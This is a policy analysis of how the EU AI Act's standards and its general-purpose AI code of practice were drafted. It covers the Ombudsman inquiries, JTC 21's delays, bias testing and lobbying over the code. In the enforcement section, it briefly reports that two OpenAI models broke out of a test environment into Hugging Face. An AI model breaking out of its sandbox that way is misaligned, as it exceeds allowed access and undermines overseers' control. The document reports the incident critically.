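The Commission answered the request for documents in August. The department responsible said it didn't receive agendas or minutes directly and had nothing that showed the experts' affiliations. But the Commission had explained in January that minutes go onto an online platform after each meeting, and it later told the Ombudsman that five officials in its AI Office, and a few elsewhere, could log in to JTC 21's folders. So some officials could apparently read minutes that the Commission didn't consider itself to hold. The platform's list of members gives only the national body that appointed each expert, so the Commission itself may not know how many of them work for Microsoft.

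#### The legal argument for openness

The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over crushed stone used in a Dublin building, the Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private organisation writes it, partly because the Commission closely monitors the work. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, which normally cost money. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people must be able to read the law. By March 2025 the Commission had received about 350 requests for such standards, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU.

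Corporate Europe Observatory argued that if the finished standard is law, the public should also be able to see who is writing it and what they are discussing.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into the complaint on September 26, 2025. In the opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make broad discretionary choices as well as technical ones. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this position hard to reconcile with the case law and asked the Commission 13 questions.

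#### The Commission's defence

In its February 2026 reply, the Commission conceded that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, including a duty to monitor it in detail. But it maintained that it couldn't dictate the technical content.

The Commission still refused to release the minutes. A harmonised standard has legal effect only after the Commission cites it, and no standard written for the AI Act had reached that stage. The Commission argued that drafts and minutes were therefore not part of EU law, so the 2024 judgment didn't cover them. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that anyone could comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

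This is a fair reading of a judgment that was based on legal effect, but it is less convincing as a reason for secrecy. A member of the public who comments on a bias test during the enquiry can see the proposed text, but not that an earlier draft was stricter or that a vendor's employee proposed the change. If that information comes out after the Commission has cited the standard, it is too late to affect the text.

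The Commission also defended the presence of industry, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes technical experts who know how companies build AI systems, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to model its rules on those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission said such rules would be unsuitable because they would shut out every company that provides AI.

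The concern about expertise is reasonable, as the EPA's bar on grant holders showed in a different field, but it applies only to the most drastic version of the proposal. Publishing an expert's employer, or a consultant's client, would exclude nobody. American advisory committees include industry representatives even though their membership lists are public. The Commission replied to the disclosure proposal mainly by saying that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, and that the two bodies' internal procedures were their own affair.

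#### The decision of November 2026

Anjinho wrote again on April 30, 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitored JTC 21, but thought important questions about transparency remained. The Court had taken no position on whether the public could see agendas, minutes or lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting by mid-June to find out what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

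The inquiry closed on November 25, 2026, with a finding of no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase the participation of civil society. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested several ways to do so. The Ombudsman's press release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with that request.

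The Ombudsman rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claim of poor administration by the Commission but gave the group some support on transparency. The resulting suggestions are not binding on the Commission, CEN or CENELEC. The Ombudsman was not deciding whether JTC 21 is balanced, and the published summary includes no count of the committee's members.

On October 7, 2026, seven weeks before the decision, the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 regulation, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a technology policy group. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) describes the proposal's aims as faster standards and more representation for smaller companies. The European Parliament and the member states can amend the proposal, so they could still require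 standards bodies to publish who employs or pays the people writing a harmonised standard.

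## How late and how sound Europe's AI standards are

The European Commission wanted its AI standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of them in July 2026, the same month the EU postponed the duties that companies would have used the standards to meet.

### From the 2023 request to the first cited standard

When the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, the AI Act was still a proposal. The EU published the final text in July 2024, which left JTC 21 only nine months to finish the standards once it knew exactly what the law required. In April 2025, ETUC reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) that drafts would enter public consultation over the summer, and it warned of delays.

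The Commission then issued a revised request with a new deadline of August 2026, the month the Act's high-risk duties were due to begin. In September 2025 the committee's secretariat projected that the first standards would arrive in the second half of 2026, according to its slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Even on that schedule, companies might have had to comply before any standard was finished.

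The table compares three reports on the main drafts. The first two come from the June 2025 and December editions of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The third is a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

| Draft | June 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | In committee ballot | In public enquiry until January 22 | Published |
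| Risk management | In committee ballot | More than 400 "reconsideration requests" under review | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Committee draft | Public enquiry planned for January | In development, split into three |
| Cybersecurity | Public enquiry planned for July | Under comprehensive redrafting | In development |
| Conformity assessment | Committee ballot planned by September | Editorial team relaunched | In development |
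| Datasets and bias | Committee ballots planned for August | Working drafts not yet ready | In development |

"In development" can mean anything from a rough draft to a text awaiting its final vote, so some of these standards may be close to publication.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties should begin only when standards and other support were available, so a slow committee could have delayed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set fixed dates instead. The duties for systems such as hiring software moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved to August 2, 2028. Lawmakers cited late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, so JTC 21 isn't solely responsible for the postponement.

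The Commission cited the quality management standard, EN 18286, in a decision that took effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. As of early December, EN 18286 was apparently still the only AI Act standard the Commission had cited. It would have arrived ten weeks after companies had to comply under the original calendar, but under the new one, companies with hiring software have more than 13 months to apply it.

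### Why the drafts ran late

The secretariat told member states that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus among many stakeholders took time, and that many of the experts who joined were new to drafting standards. ETUC reported from the committee's November 2025 meeting that the Commission blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Neither the secretariat nor the Commission is neutral, since the secretariat is unlikely to say that it managed the work badly, and the Commission has little reason to dwell on having requested standards for an unfinished law.

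Inexperience seems to have caused delays. The secretariat asked national bodies to send high-quality comments and to support newly appointed experts, which suggests that weak comments were slowing the work. CEN and CENELEC also scheduled a morning "bootcamp" for June 19, 2025, about two months after the original deadline, on how to draft a harmonised standard.

Some working groups also lacked specialist knowledge. James Davenport of the University of Bath leads the group responsible for the standards on datasets and bias. He asked for help with measures of bias in his June 2025 slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025). A bias standard can't do much without such measures. Six months later, the datasets draft still needed more contributions.

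It is harder to show that the committee's range of interests caused much of the delay. The best-documented dispute, over whether to use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, held up work on quality management for more than a year. Yet JTC 21 finished the quality management standard before any of the other requested standards. Procedures inside a company are probably easier to standardise than limits on bias, so the subject may have affected the timing more than the dispute did.

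The 400 requests on risk management could reflect a clash between developers and consumer groups, or they could be mostly about wording. JTC 21's confidentiality rules make it hard for outsiders to tell.

Adopting existing international texts was quick, but it didn't produce the standards that the Act needed. Of the 11 documents that JTC 21 had published by June 2025, eight came from ISO and IEC, and the other three were technical reports, which don't set requirements. In 2024 the committee declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). This gave it more freedom to follow the Act but more text to write. For logging (the records a system keeps of its own operation), it still relied on an international draft that ISO and IEC had not finished by July 2026.

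The committee's composition therefore probably explains part of the delay, though nobody has measured how much, and more because the committee lacked skills than because its members' interests conflicted. The original timetable would have been difficult for any committee, since the law was unfinished for more than half of it and there were few earlier standards to copy. A balance requirement wouldn't necessarily have supplied the missing skills, because a committee can include every affected interest and still have nobody who knows how to write a reproducible test for bias.

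### The fast track of October 2025

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise their committees, adopted two exceptional measures to publish the main standards by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided that a draft could skip the formal vote if its public enquiry had a positive result.

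Working groups normally write the drafts themselves. For the six delayed drafts, they would instead receive a text from the smaller group "for information and final comments", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Members outside the smaller group could still object, but they lost much of their chance to shape the text during drafting.

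Skipping the formal vote could matter more to outsiders. Suppose a group representing job applicants points out during the enquiry that a bias test using 200 applications per group will miss most five-point gaps. If the national bodies still support the draft and the vote is skipped, the committee will deal with the comment in the next version. In the meantime, companies could follow the weak test and, if the Commission cited the standard, have a presumption of conformity.

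The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The Commission supported the measures. CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that it had consulted the EU-funded organisations for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, and that the public enquiry remained open to everyone.

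No published figures show how many people lost a role in drafting. About 200 people registered for the committee's meeting in November 2025, compared with just over 160 participants in May, so the fast track didn't put people off attending. But attendance is a poor measure of effective participation when a smaller group is writing the text.

The quality management standard seems to have kept its formal vote. Its public enquiry closed in January 2026, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a formal approval vote closing on June 11. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC welcomed the result and said its experts had contributed from the beginning. This is some evidence of legitimacy among participants, but it comes from only one of them.

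The small drafting group is the closest thing to a test of whether a narrower membership would work faster, because the subject and the parent committee stayed the same. The early results are not impressive. The quality management draft was probably not among the six delayed drafts, because it was about to enter public enquiry when the boards acted. Nine months later, CEN and CENELEC had published none of the other main standards. However, the boards gave the group the drafts that were furthest behind, which may have been the hardest. A fair comparison would measure how quickly each draft moved before and after the change.

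### What the Commission found in the drafts

In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, the Commission reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act. About a dozen officials from its digital department and its in-house research centre took part. They used a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which the European Commission described in its reply to the Ombudsman. Among other things, a standard should:

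- be consistent with EU law, without interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably;
- be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices;
- contain reproducible tests that can show objectively whether a product meets the requirements;
- set requirements for the product instead of for the company's competence or resources.

A bias standard that required vendors to test "a sufficient number" of applications would not be clear enough, because one vendor could choose 200 and another 1,800. Two laboratories could then reach opposite verdicts on the same software.

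The main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. These are serious faults so close to a deadline, but the Commission's short summary doesn't indicate how many drafts had each one. The summary isn't evidence of capture either, because vague requirements can suit companies that want an easy test, but inexperienced drafters write them too. To tell the difference, a researcher would need the earlier drafts and the comments on them, which are confidential.

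Such a review delayed the cybersecurity standard but may well have made it sounder. JTC 21 had expected to put the draft out for public enquiry in July 2025. The Commission then found that it needed a series of improvements before it could support a presumption of conformity, and by December the drafting team was rewriting it. In November the Commission told JTC 21 that it would assess all the requested standards before their public enquiries, so that the committee would learn about such problems sooner.

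#### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated as early as May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act. The Commission later ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, which requires makers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It found "foundational differences" between the two texts in the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system.

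ISO/IEC 42001 may still help a company control its own risks, and JTC 21 later held an enquiry, from November 2025 to February 2026, on adopting it as a European standard. Only EN 18286 is meant to satisfy the European AI law, but a company could reasonably assume that a European standard for AI management does so too.

#### How much the first citation proves

EN 18286 passed the Commission's review about three months after its adoption. The review was a meaningful check, because the Commission had already rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the same purpose. But it was not fully independent, since Commission officials had advised the committee throughout and badly wanted finished standards.

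EN 18286 also covers only part of what a company needs. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, so a hiring-software vendor can follow it and still not know how much its product's results may differ between men and women. Nobody knows yet whether the standard leads to safer products, because the duties it supports haven't started.

### Why nobody standardised Article 10(5)

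To check whether hiring software ranks ethnic minorities unfairly low, a vendor needs to know which applicants belong to a minority. EU data protection law restricts the use of such information, but Article 10(5) of the AI Act allowed makers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data where this was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They could do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not let them detect and correct the bias effectively. They also had to protect the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, delete it afterwards and record why they had needed it.

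According to Davenport's June 2025 slides, the working group was not writing a standard for Article 10(5) because the article was a conditional permission rather than a requirement, there was little earlier work to build on, and the committee lacked "specific knowledge". Davenport asked how anyone would standardise phrases like "strictly necessary" and "cannot be effectively fulfilled", and invited people to help.

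Suppose the vendor first tests its software on invented applications and finds a two-point gap between ethnic groups. The true gap might be five points, but the vendor can't discover this without the sensitive data it is seeking permission to use. A standard could suggest, for example, a small comparison using volunteers who consent. It would have to specify how many volunteers the vendor needs, and how much worse the invented applications must perform before real data becomes necessary. Writing that would take expertise in both statistics and data protection law, ideally in the same person.

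More specialists could have solved part of this problem, but a balance rule alone might not have brought them in, because a consumer representative might understand privacy well and still not know how to compare two sets of test data.

Better membership might not have been enough either. Committees write harmonised standards mainly to show companies how to meet requirements, whereas companies can choose whether to use a permission. Deciding what is "strictly necessary" also requires a legal judgement that can depend on the facts of each case.

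The 2026 regulation deleted Article 10(5) and moved its contents to a new Article 4a, but kept both of the phrases that troubled Davenport. It also extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the makers and users of other AI systems and models, so more people now have to decide what those phrases mean.

### Whether a committee can settle questions of rights

Some of the AI Act's requirements protect fundamental rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Critics argue that a technical committee can't settle how far those rights extend, whoever its members are. Measuring how often software rejects qualified women doesn't determine what rate is acceptable, and JTC 21's members have no public mandate to decide that. Adding more consumers or trade unionists would bring in more views, but voters wouldn't have chosen those members either.

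Suppose a standard allowed the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women to differ by up to five percentage points. A vendor whose product shortlisted 50% of the men and 46% of the women would pass, although among 10,000 women, 400 fewer would be shortlisted than if they were men. The women could still sue under discrimination law, because a presumption of conformity with the AI Act doesn't settle whether an employer discriminated, but most would never learn about the gap.

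The scope of the bias standard already involves such a choice. In December 2025, ETUC described it as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Providers and deployers are the companies that make and use the system, and the description doesn't mention bias unwanted by the people being ranked. It does refer to "the context of the AI Act", which may bring in their rights, depending on how the committee interprets the Act.

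The EU's Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, calls in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* for standards to remain technical tools that don't interfere with workers' rights, working conditions or collective bargaining. It also calls for more trade unions and civil society groups to take part, so it evidently doesn't think broader participation is enough on its own.

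CEN-CENELEC, by contrast, maintains that Europe needs standards to ensure that AI respects human rights. There is a good practical case for this. Without a standard, the vendor will usually be the first to decide how to test for bias. A standard could require every vendor to measure bias in the same way, record why it considered the result acceptable and show the record to the authorities. Regulators and courts would then have better evidence for their decisions.

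Standardising the procedure gives companies less certainty and is hard to reconcile with the Commission's checklist. Under the checklist, a committee should avoid interpreting the law, which it arguably does if it sets a maximum gap. It should also avoid leaving room for arbitrary choices, but if it leaves the number out, each vendor has to choose one. The W3C engineers' solution of letting each website declare its own rules isn't available here, because a law that protects people's rights can't let every company decide what compliance means.

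The Commission points to other safeguards. It reviews each standard before citing it, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object afterwards. The Commission can then keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. These powers give public bodies the final say, but an objection comes only after the standard has gained legal effect. At a webinar in April 2025, speakers from the EU's fundamental rights agency and ANEC wanted continuing assessment of risks and flexible standards, because AI keeps changing and a fixed limit could soon be out of date.

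The critics are right that balanced membership can't give a private committee the authority to decide how much discrimination is tolerable. That is a reason to leave such limits to lawmakers or regulators, but it doesn't count against standards for measuring bias or documenting data. The two are hard to separate because many clauses both specify methods and affect what discrimination is tolerated. Even the choice of which groups to compare determines whose disadvantage a test can detect.

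### The Commission's alternative

Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications", its own technical rules for meeting the Act's requirements. A company that follows them is presumed to meet those requirements, as it would be if it followed a cited standard. The Commission could therefore use them when a committee fails to deliver a standard or produces an inadequate one.

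In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delays but did not plan to use this power. It valued standards committees for reflecting the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society, and wanted to keep supporting JTC 21. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment.

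Guidance is quicker to change, but it can't replace a cited standard for a company that wants a presumption of conformity. Writing a specification would probably also be much harder for the Commission than reviewing one. It has some AI experts, but it argued in the same reply that standards work needs technical knowledge from industry. Copying JTC 21's unfinished drafts might not be simple either, because CEN and CENELEC acquire the rights to exploit what their experts contribute.

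Common specifications would at least leave value judgements to a public institution. Those judgements still wouldn't be technical, and the Commission would have to defend a maximum bias gap to companies and applicants who disliked it. That may be another reason to prefer a committee, though the Commission didn't give it.

The Commission's decision to hold back also weakened its threat to replace JTC 21's work. The American grid regulator's directive had a deadline, and NERC's board stepped in when members kept rejecting a draft. JTC 21's members, by contrast, knew in early 2026 that the Commission had no plans to replace their work, and by July they knew that the high-risk duties would start later. If the Commission starts on a specification only after a finished bias standard fails its review, it will have to finish the specification before December 2027 for vendors of hiring software to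 have it in time.

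## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, drafted by independent experts

JTC 21 writes standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. For general-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, the AI Act relies on a code of practice. Instead of using a standards committee, the European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code. The experts consulted about a thousand people and then settled the wording themselves. The people they consulted had no vote, so there was no consensus body whose membership needed balancing.

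The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risks", such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act either way. Signing also offers less legal protection than following a cited standard. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), the code gives no presumption of conformity, though companies may use it to help show that they comply.

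### The 13 drafters

The Commission's AI Office invited experts to apply as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and announced its choices on September 30, 2024. The announcement, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted, lists expertise, independence, and geographical and gender balance as selection criteria, but not balance between interests. An opinion article in Euronews (2024) had urged the AI Office to choose on merit and to look for people who could run a committee as well as people who understood the models.

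Most of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs worked or studied at universities. They included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the copyright law professor Alexander Peukert and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. None was working for a company that made general-purpose models, although one vice-chair had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. None represented consumers, workers or publishers either. Like the independent members of American advisory committees, the 13 did not officially represent any group.

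The drafters were independent of industry but not necessarily neutral, since several had made their careers studying the dangers of advanced AI. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and criticizes the second draft as too prescriptive.

### Who could talk to them

Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting, and the AI Office received almost 430 submissions to a separate consultation. The drafters published a first version on November 14, 2024, a second in December and a third in March 2025. After each one, participants could comment at online meetings or in writing.

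The European Commission announced from the start that it would also invite companies that make general-purpose models to separate workshops with the chairs in every drafting round, because the code was mainly addressed to these companies. It promised to make minutes available to all participants.

In *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, participants said they never received those minutes. They also described meetings where they couldn't unmute themselves or type comments. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Deadlines to request a speaking slot could pass before the AI Office shared the document under discussion. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and the organisers told them that only minor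 changes were still possible.

Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. It was right by number of organisations. Fifteen of the companies on the reported invitation list for the provider workshops were American, nearly half the total, which implies a little over 30 companies. The AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations, so the model makers were about 8% of them. Developers would have counted as underrepresented under a balance rule based on seats, even though they had the best access to the people writing the text.

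#### The consultants

The Commission also paid three outside firms to support the AI Office. One, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Another belonged to Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The third, the think tank CEPS, had large technology companies among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A careless or slanted summary could keep an argument from reaching the drafters, but the investigation found no example of this. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who studies conflicts of interest, told the campaigners that such ties aren't automatically a conflict but could be a political problem. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two groups took the matter to the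 European Ombudsman in June.

#### The defence of separate workshops

The Commission had not responded to the investigation's findings when they were published. Its original justification for the workshops has some merit, since only the companies know how they train and test their models, and drafters who never spoke to them could easily have written requirements that nobody could meet. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act didn't oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. In their opening statement to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs invited written feedback from every participant and pointed readers to two sets of questions and answers and an explanatory guide.

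None of this explains why participants didn't get the minutes. Much of the investigation rests on interviews, some anonymous, conducted by groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. But the Commission itself announced the separate workshops, so the dispute is over whether unequal access was justified and whether it changed the code.

### What changed between drafts

The table follows three disputed points. The descriptions of the second and third drafts come from Corporate Europe Observatory's report.

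| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that companies must assess | An optional risk to consider | Not among the four risks that companies must always assess, but they must consider fundamental rights when looking for others |
| Training data obtained from third parties | Copyright "due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information | No separate measure |
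| Output that infringes copyright | A prohibition on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards, and a ban on infringing uses in the model's terms |

The four risks in the final code are weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

#### Illegal discrimination

Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for measures against large-scale illegal discrimination to become optional. Civil society groups wanted them to be mandatory. In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), participants protested that the third draft had also made measures against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary.

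The third draft gave the two companies what they had asked for. But the companies had sent their papers to EU member states, so any influence the papers had on the drafters may have come through national governments or the Commission instead of the workshops.

The drafters could also have had a legal reason to drop discrimination from the list. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A small, old model can reject thousands of qualified women, so discrimination arguably doesn't meet that definition. But the same definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the drafters could reasonably have kept discrimination on the list.

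The politics also changed between the second and third drafts. In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden", and the American vice-president attacked European regulation at a summit in Paris. A letter from the American government criticising the code is less likely to have influenced the third draft, since reports of the letter appeared only in late April, after that draft.

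By Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, the evidence of intent is good, and the text clearly moved towards what the companies wanted. The evidence that their pressure caused this change is weaker. Minutes of the provider workshops, or the drafters' own notes on why they dropped discrimination from the list, would help settle whether it did. W3C's chairs, by contrast, published a memorandum explaining why they chose one Do Not Track text over the other.

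#### Copyright

The companies fought harder over copyright, according to a non-profit representative who followed the talks. Google and Microsoft argued that the early drafts would reverse the burden of proof by making them show that they had complied with copyright law. Writers' organisations replied that authors can't complain about the use of a book if nobody tells them which books a company used.

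The companies did well on training data, where the drafters reduced a duty to investigate to a duty to make reasonable efforts and then dropped it. But the final code is firmer on output than the third draft. The drafters probably would not have strengthened that measure at the last stage if the companies had dictated the text.

### The threat not to sign

Companies also had influence that didn't depend on access, because the code was voluntary and they could refuse to sign it. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures. In early 2025, Meta's chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes.

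An independent drafter who cared only about safety would choose a weaker code over a stricter one if enough additional companies would sign it. Suppose a strict code would halve some risk at every company that signs, but only companies with 40% of the market would sign. If the others do nothing, the overall risk falls by 20%. A weaker code that cuts the risk by 30% at each signatory, and is signed by companies with 90% of the market, reduces the overall risk by 27%.

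The calculation changes if the law makes companies that refuse to sign reduce the risk anyway. If each of them must cut it by 20%, the strict code achieves a 32% cut overall and the weaker one 29%. The threat not to sign is therefore most powerful when the law is poorly enforced, and the Commission couldn't enforce the law against these companies until a year after their duties began.

The Commission could issue its own common rules if it judged the code inadequate, and it could make an approved code generally valid across the EU. The drafters could have pointed to either power when a company threatened to withdraw. As with common specifications, though, the Commission would have needed the time and the will to use it.

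### Ten weeks late, with most of the big companies

The Act required the code to be ready by May 2, 2025. The Commission published it on July 10, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the companies' duties began. That was still quick, a little over nine months after the opening meeting. The law was final before the drafters started, and their job was easier than JTC 21's, because a code can commit a company to assess a risk, whereas a harmonised standard is supposed to contain reproducible tests.

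Another dispute over access arose in the last few weeks of drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access. This criticism concerns the Commission more than the 13 experts, and it suggests that a drafter's independence matters less if officials can reopen the text after the public consultation has ended.

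The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code in August. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it (EPR, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*), as did OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

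Google signed the code after casting doubt on its participation earlier in the year. We can't tell from its signature alone whether the concessions persuaded it or it would have signed a stricter code. Meta was invited to the provider workshops but didn't support the code, so access didn't guarantee a company's support.

#### How others received it

Outside the industry, opinion was divided. Reporters Without Borders walked out before the drafting ended. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would get worse without them, though one representative worried that staying let the organisers "rubber stamp" the result. The European Writers' Council complained to Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure". Eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed great concern about the third draft's treatment of discrimination. But the two co-chairs of the Parliament's working group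 on the Act welcomed the final version as timely and practical, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

The Commission described the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders". Most of them could comment on the design but could not approve or reject it.

### The gap in the energy data

The Act requires companies to keep up-to-date information about the energy their general-purpose models consume, including during development. The code appears to excuse them in some cases if they lack the data. In July 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, called this a loophole and asked the Commission to fix it before approving the code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*).

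The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate and couldn't amend one part. Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in October, and she opened an inquiry on February 19, 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that she asked the Commission to explain why it thought it had no power to assess individual elements, and how it would decide whether to make the code generally valid.

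Anjinho closed the inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*). Separately, the Commission has consulted on how to measure the energy AI uses in training and operation, which could make it harder for a company to argue that it has no figure to report.

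The exemption is a small part of the code, but it shows a weakness in using temporary drafters. The 13 experts had finished their work by the time Lagodinsky complained, and the Commission said it could not correct a single clause. A permanent standards committee can revise its own text after a complaint, even if it does so slowly.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Until August 2, 2026, the Commission couldn't fine a company for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict a model's sale. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. When it sets a fine, it must consider any commitments the company has made under the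 code, so signing has some value even without a presumption of conformity.

Companies that declined to sign are subject to the same powers. That makes refusing to sign less attractive than it was in 2025, and if the Commission revises the code, its drafters should have a stronger position than the first group did. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI published an account of how its safety practices match the code two days before the powers began.

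The start of enforcement also drew attention to what the Commission doesn't know. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The code contains commitments on reporting serious incidents. Benifei's complaint is a reason to check whether these commitments bring information to officials quickly enough, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke them.

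There is little evidence yet on whether the code makes models safer. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal study the European Commission published in October 2026, examines the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Companies must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the management works. The expert drafters chose a sensible structure, and the study relates these roles to good practice in other safety-critical industries. But the code left companies unsure what to do first, and 15 months after it came out, the study finds a need for clarification and supplies a detailed checklist.

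### The case for independent drafters

The best argument for this method is that nobody with a financial interest can delay the text, as members of the Do Not Track group could. Model developers could criticise a draft, but the experts would publish the next one whether or not the developers were satisfied. Independent drafters can also write a consistent document instead of compromising on every clause, and their names are public, unlike those of most of JTC 21's experts.

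The method depends heavily on whoever appoints the drafters. The Commission chose all 13, ran the meetings, hired the consultants and judged the result. An agency that wanted a weak code could pick experts who favoured one.

Having independent experts draft the code also takes away formal rights that a weaker group can have under ANSI's rules, such as a vote and an appeal. Participants' influence on the code depended on whether a drafter read their comment and found it convincing. Well-staffed companies could repeat their arguments in workshops, in national capitals and in meetings with the Commission. One non-profit employee said that large technology firms had more people on their policy teams than all the civil society organisations combined.

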